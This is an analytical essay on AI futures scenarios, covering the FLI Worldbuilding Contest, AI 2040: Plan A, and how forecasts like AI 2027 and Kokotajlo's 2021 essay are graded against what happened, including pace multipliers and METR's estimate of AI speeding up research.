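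The Future of Life Institute replied in a note added to the post that the assumptions should direct entrants to exactly this problem, because they would have to work out how the world avoids power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest*, Aguirre, who is at the institute, acknowledged a tension between AGI and a world not so different from today's, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. One of the organisers also pointed out that a fast takeoff was not certain, since the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than five years. By that forecast, the world described in the rules is possible but less likely than the alternative.

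Mako Yass, who won first prize, told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* podcast that he entered because people were calling the requirements impossible and he saw holes in their argument. In his world, researchers learn to read an AI's predictions about the future. A test might show, for instance, that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Frightened by such results, countries form a global alliance to build AGI safely. By 2037 the average user of light virtual-reality glasses spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual space, and people from different organisations mix so freely there that an arms race becomes difficult to run.

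Readers can dispute each of these steps. For example, a government that saw such a test result might classify it and carry on. But Yass did address how the world gets through the dangerous years, so the institute's reply is fair for an entry like his. The rules didn't require this thoroughness. An entrant could deal with arms races in under 250 words, and each year of the timeline needed only two events of any kind. The contest also couldn't show how likely a catastrophe is, because the rules excluded every path that contained one.

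### *AI 2040: Plan A*

A writer can also fix a policy and ask what the world would look like if governments adopted it. The team behind *AI 2027*, with some new members, did this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, delaying it until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence with computing power as the target.

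AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is partly a demonstration of scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which it succeeds. For a proposal to pause AI development once it becomes dangerous, the writer has to decide which test result triggers the pause, who acts on it, and what companies in other countries do the following month. *AI 2040* argues that most AI policy proposals fail when worked out in this detail, or turn out to have side effects that their supporters don't admit. It suggests that few people try the method because scrutinising their own policy brings up awkward problems, while scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

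*Plan A* recommends a plan that its writers don't expect to be carried out, and predicts the effects it would have. Scott Alexander called the whole scenario "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The predicted effects include numbers that readers can check as they would a contest entry. GDP could double every year even with the slowdown, according to the summary of a Kokotajlo interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a footnote to the scenario, which a commenter quoted under the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Ten yearly doublings would multiply GDP by 1,024, while 200-fold growth over a decade averages about 70% a year, so GDP can double every year for only part of the decade. Even 70% is far above the 42% in the earlier example, although governments in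 this scenario are holding AI back.

Recommendation and prediction overlap, because recommending the deal involves predicting its effects, including whether it lasts. The scenario needs the deal to last for eleven years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario authors' own analysis gives it roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, so its chance of lasting long enough is about even.

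Friedman's main criticism concerns the step before that. Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just stipulate the political transformation the policy depends on. The authors individually put the chance of Plan A at only 3% to 15%. When they wrote *AI 2027*, they couldn't come up with a believable account of even a somewhat longer pause. They have now published a scenario with a ten-year delay, and the format lets them recommend the step they had been unable to explain.

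Tóth Csaba, commenting on the launch post, pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, which are unpopular with many voters. Tóth thought the government already had the legal authority to do this. Leaders who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and leaders who didn't believe in it would have no reason to make a deal with China. Scenario scrutiny should bring out problems like this one, which affects the years just before the deal, where the plan is weakest.

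*Plan A* anticipates some of this. It compares its task to planning for a third world war, which is also nearly impossible to predict but which armies still rehearse in detail. It asks critics to judge it against other actual plans, not against a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Séb Krier objected that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi defends the scenario on the ground that unlikely things do happen, and that a future without any would be even more unlikely. That is a good answer to a complaint about one surprising event among many, but it doesn't answer Friedman, because here the whole plan depends on the unlikely event.

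### What a path can prove

A finished path shows that its writers looked for contradictions between the present and the ending and were able to write around any they found. This helps answer people who say the ending is impossible, as some did about the contest rules, but it doesn't show that the path is likely. *AI 2040* is about as detailed as such scenarios get, and it gives its own scenario at most a 15% chance. Having more paths doesn't necessarily help either. The contest drew 144 entries about a good 2045, but the rules required that ending, so the number of entries isn't evidence that it will happen.

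The ways a policy could fail also matter. Suppose the US and China sign the deal in 2029 and it collapses in 2034. By then dozens of companies have caught up with the leaders, as the plan intended, and the race could resume with many more competitors than before. They might also have five years of shared safety research they would otherwise have lacked. Whether the deal was worth attempting depends on which of these effects matters more, and readers can't judge that from a story in which the deal holds.

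## Checking a dated scenario against what happened

As a scenario's dates pass, anyone can grade it by listing its claims about those dates and deciding whether each came true. Some graders also score how surprising a claim was when the author made it. For a number, such as a company's revenue, they can measure how far the actual figure has moved towards the predicted one. Each step involves choices, and the grader already knows which ones would make the author look more accurate.

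### How a grade can mislead

One sentence of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay gives the size, cost, training time and chip use of the biggest models of 2023, which a grader can count as one claim or four. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) tried using a language model to pick out the essay's claims. The model merged some claims that he had kept separate, but it also found two that he had missed, one of them about 2022, which Kokotajlo had put in brackets in the entry for 2024.

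Vague wording makes a prediction harder to check. Kokotajlo wrote that nothing "substantially bigger" than the models of 2023 would appear in 2024. Spicer thought this was one of Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Both readings are fair, since Kokotajlo didn't say how much bigger a model had to be. A prediction that gives a number still has to be compared with the right model. One prediction was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Spicer first compared this with a model that had used less than a tenth as many. A commenter then pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and he agreed that it was a much better match.

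A scenario can also predict an event correctly but give the wrong year. Kokotajlo foresaw the fight between the United States and China over chip exports but put it in 2024, two years too late. His prediction counts as correct only if the grader ignores the date.

Any scenario that starts from the present also contains claims that were nearly certain to come true, and enough of them will give it a good score. The late 2025 entry in *AI 2027* describes a company training a model to follow a written specification. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) marked this as true but called it "an easy one", because companies were already doing it when the scenario came out.

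### Spicer's grades for the 2021 essay

In February 2025, Spicer graded the 35 claims he found about the years 2022 to 2024. He gave each one 2 points if it was right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

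The totals here are the sums of his yearly rows. His own totals line has 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which is an addition error.

Because some claims were easy to get right, Spicer also scored each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). All the claims he marked wrong scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear misses were all on speculative questions. Spicer thought the two furthest off were that AI hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage that year. He found seven chip factories that had opened since 2022, none of which could make the most advanced chips.

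Multiplying correctness by difficulty gave an average score of 3.37 out of 10. Arb, a research firm that had graded famous futurists in the same way, gave Isaac Asimov 2.50. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A better test would grade other people's forecasts from 2021 by the same rules.

These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel. Lifland didn't review them all carefully and doesn't endorse every score. The decline from 78% to 44% is expected as a story gets further from its starting point, but the subject matter may also contribute. Spicer had the impression that the technical claims did better than those about society, and much of the 2024 entry is about propaganda and censorship.

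### Right about agents, wrong about how they would come

Kokotajlo reviewed the same essay with Collier in 2026, the last year it covers. He had placed useful AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and they arrived on time. But in his scenario, companies developed them by training language models to play games, most notably the negotiation game Diplomacy. "That was totally wrong," he said. Companies had instead trained the models on exercises in mathematics, coding and web research.

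In the story, AI succeeds at Diplomacy in 2025, and assistants that can do paid work come a year later. An AI called Cicero was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022, although its opponents did not know they were facing a machine. A reader who relied on that one-year gap to anticipate what came next would have seen Cicero and expected those assistants in 2023.

He had also expected people to play video games with their assistants. He hadn't considered that processing the images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue, which he said he could have worked out with some "napkin math".

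The forecast of mass AI propaganda largely failed, and Kokotajlo agreed that the internet had not split along political lines as it does in his story. He had assumed that technology companies would go on using moderation to favour the left, and the right would leave and build its own platforms. Instead, that kind of moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. He was less sure about the propaganda itself, whose effect might be negligible, or as large as he had predicted but unnoticed. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so a grader can't settle the claim.

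Even where he was right, Kokotajlo thought he "got lucky with nailing the exact years". He had reasoned about what the obvious next product would be, which is a more reliable way to predict the order of events than their dates.

### *AI 2027* at 65% of its own speed

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo used a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall figure for the 2025 predictions at about 0.65. The individual measures varied widely:

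- **Fixing software bugs:** The scenario had AI going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%. At the end of the year it was 81%, still short of the scenario's mid-year figure.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Length of coding tasks:** Progress on METR's time horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because the published graph contained an error.

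The last of these shows that a multiplier can depend on which version of the prediction the grader uses, because the model was about right but the curve readers saw was too fast.

The overall figure depends on how the grader averages. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than AI's actual abilities. That is reasonable, and it lowered their own scenario's score, so they can't have chosen the method to make the scenario look better.

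Most of the story's other claims about 2025 held up, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. But the story placed OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the authors estimate that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, "weeks, not months" behind. However, the scenario was only about four months old in August, so a one-month delay means events were moving at roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace. At that pace, what the scenario depicts for January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

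### Rescaling the rest of the story

The multiplier can also shift the scenario's later dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and its takeoff runs through 2027, so the takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, those periods become 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months. The takeoff then starts in late 2027 and ends in mid-2029. The same sum with the other averages gives:

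| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Using a different average therefore moves the start by almost a year and the end by a year and a half, even though the evidence is the same.

The calculation assumes that the events of 2027 will happen in the same order and be late by the same proportion as those of 2025. That is doubtful, because progress in 2025 depended mostly on people, chips and money, while in the scenario's 2027 it depends on AI doing the research. A small delay in reaching that point is weak evidence of how fast progress will be afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they allowed for this, their estimate for the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

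By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at roughly 70% to 90%. The new range no longer covers the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 or the computing predictions for late 2025, which may explain part of the rise. They thought the entry for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not happened. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power.

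### The forecasts lengthen, then shorten

A pace below 1 was unsurprising, because the scenario was faster than its writers' own median forecasts. In April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. If he was right, the scenario's 33 months would take 69 to 81 months, a pace of 0.4 to 0.5, which is slower than the observed 0.65.

Even so, both authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The table gives their median forecasts for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

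| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the change in April mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year, not three, because a new Claude model had impressed him. The trend supports the first change, but the second is a judgment that another forecaster might not share. They also cited their own grading of the scenario, which put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate an automated coder would arrive in 2028, so a result that looked like a failure for the scenario gave Kokotajlo a reason to expect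 AI sooner.

The medians moved a lot, but the ranges around them were wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### Five months ahead

By November 2026, METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up.

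In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They now all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. Before the report, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, defining AGI as AI that is better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

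Only three months earlier, the speed-up from AI had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting value. Suppose the team first estimated that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025, then lowered that estimate to 1.1. If the speed-up later rose to 1.3, the grading would show no progress even though AI had improved. The speed-up can't be measured directly, and the scenario's later dates depend on it more than on any other quantity.

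METR's estimate is also uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

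Several of the team's methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher. One continued the recent rate of progress in a straight line and reached it by the end of 2027. Another extended what employees reported about their own productivity and got mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulated futures in the team's existing model in which AI had already sped progress up by 1.7 times. This date deserves the least trust because those futures are unlikely under the model, and nobody has been able to test that part of it.

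Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR's findings, but two weeks later his main objection was that they concern only the automation of AI research. The team treats more AI research as the way to get from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, which Tadepalli counts as superintelligence. People who expect a long wait usually dispute that step, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research and that collecting it takes time however good the researcher is. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

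The objection is sound, but it applies only to the AGI forecast, not to the superhuman researcher. Against the part about the superhuman researcher, Tadepalli argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training models, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He cited a model in which doubling the usual growth of experimental computing speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. If the effects multiply, a total speed-up of 2 still leaves a factor of about 1.6 for AI and everything else, while the lower estimate of 1.4 leaves only about 1.13. His argument is therefore a serious objection only if METR's central figure is too high.

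Tadepalli also distrusted the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models instead of a much older one. He calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

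In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the team's change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months.

### What accurate early years say about later ones

A scenario's good record should count for more when the alternatives made the same outcomes less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will soon transform its own development, and 80% to the view that progress will stay gradual. Under the fast view, there was an 80% chance of a year much like 2025, with useful but unreliable agents and fast-growing revenue. If the chance under the gradual view was 60%, the reader should now put the fast view at 25%. If it was only 20%, the reader should put the fast view at 50%. Most of the claims graded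 so far are closer to the 60% case, because many people who doubted a fast takeoff also expected better agents in 2025.

The next predictions to come due could also prove right without a takeoff following. *AI 2027* predicts that the leading company will earn $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 and be worth $2.5 trillion. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that the end of the year would still be too early to be confident either way. METR's estimate is more informative because it concerns the mechanism behind the scenario's later entries, though it covers only one company over a short period.

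These writers have been good at anticipating what companies would build and sell, but much worse at anticipating politics. This matters for 2027 because politics drives much of the plot of *AI 2027* from early that year onwards.
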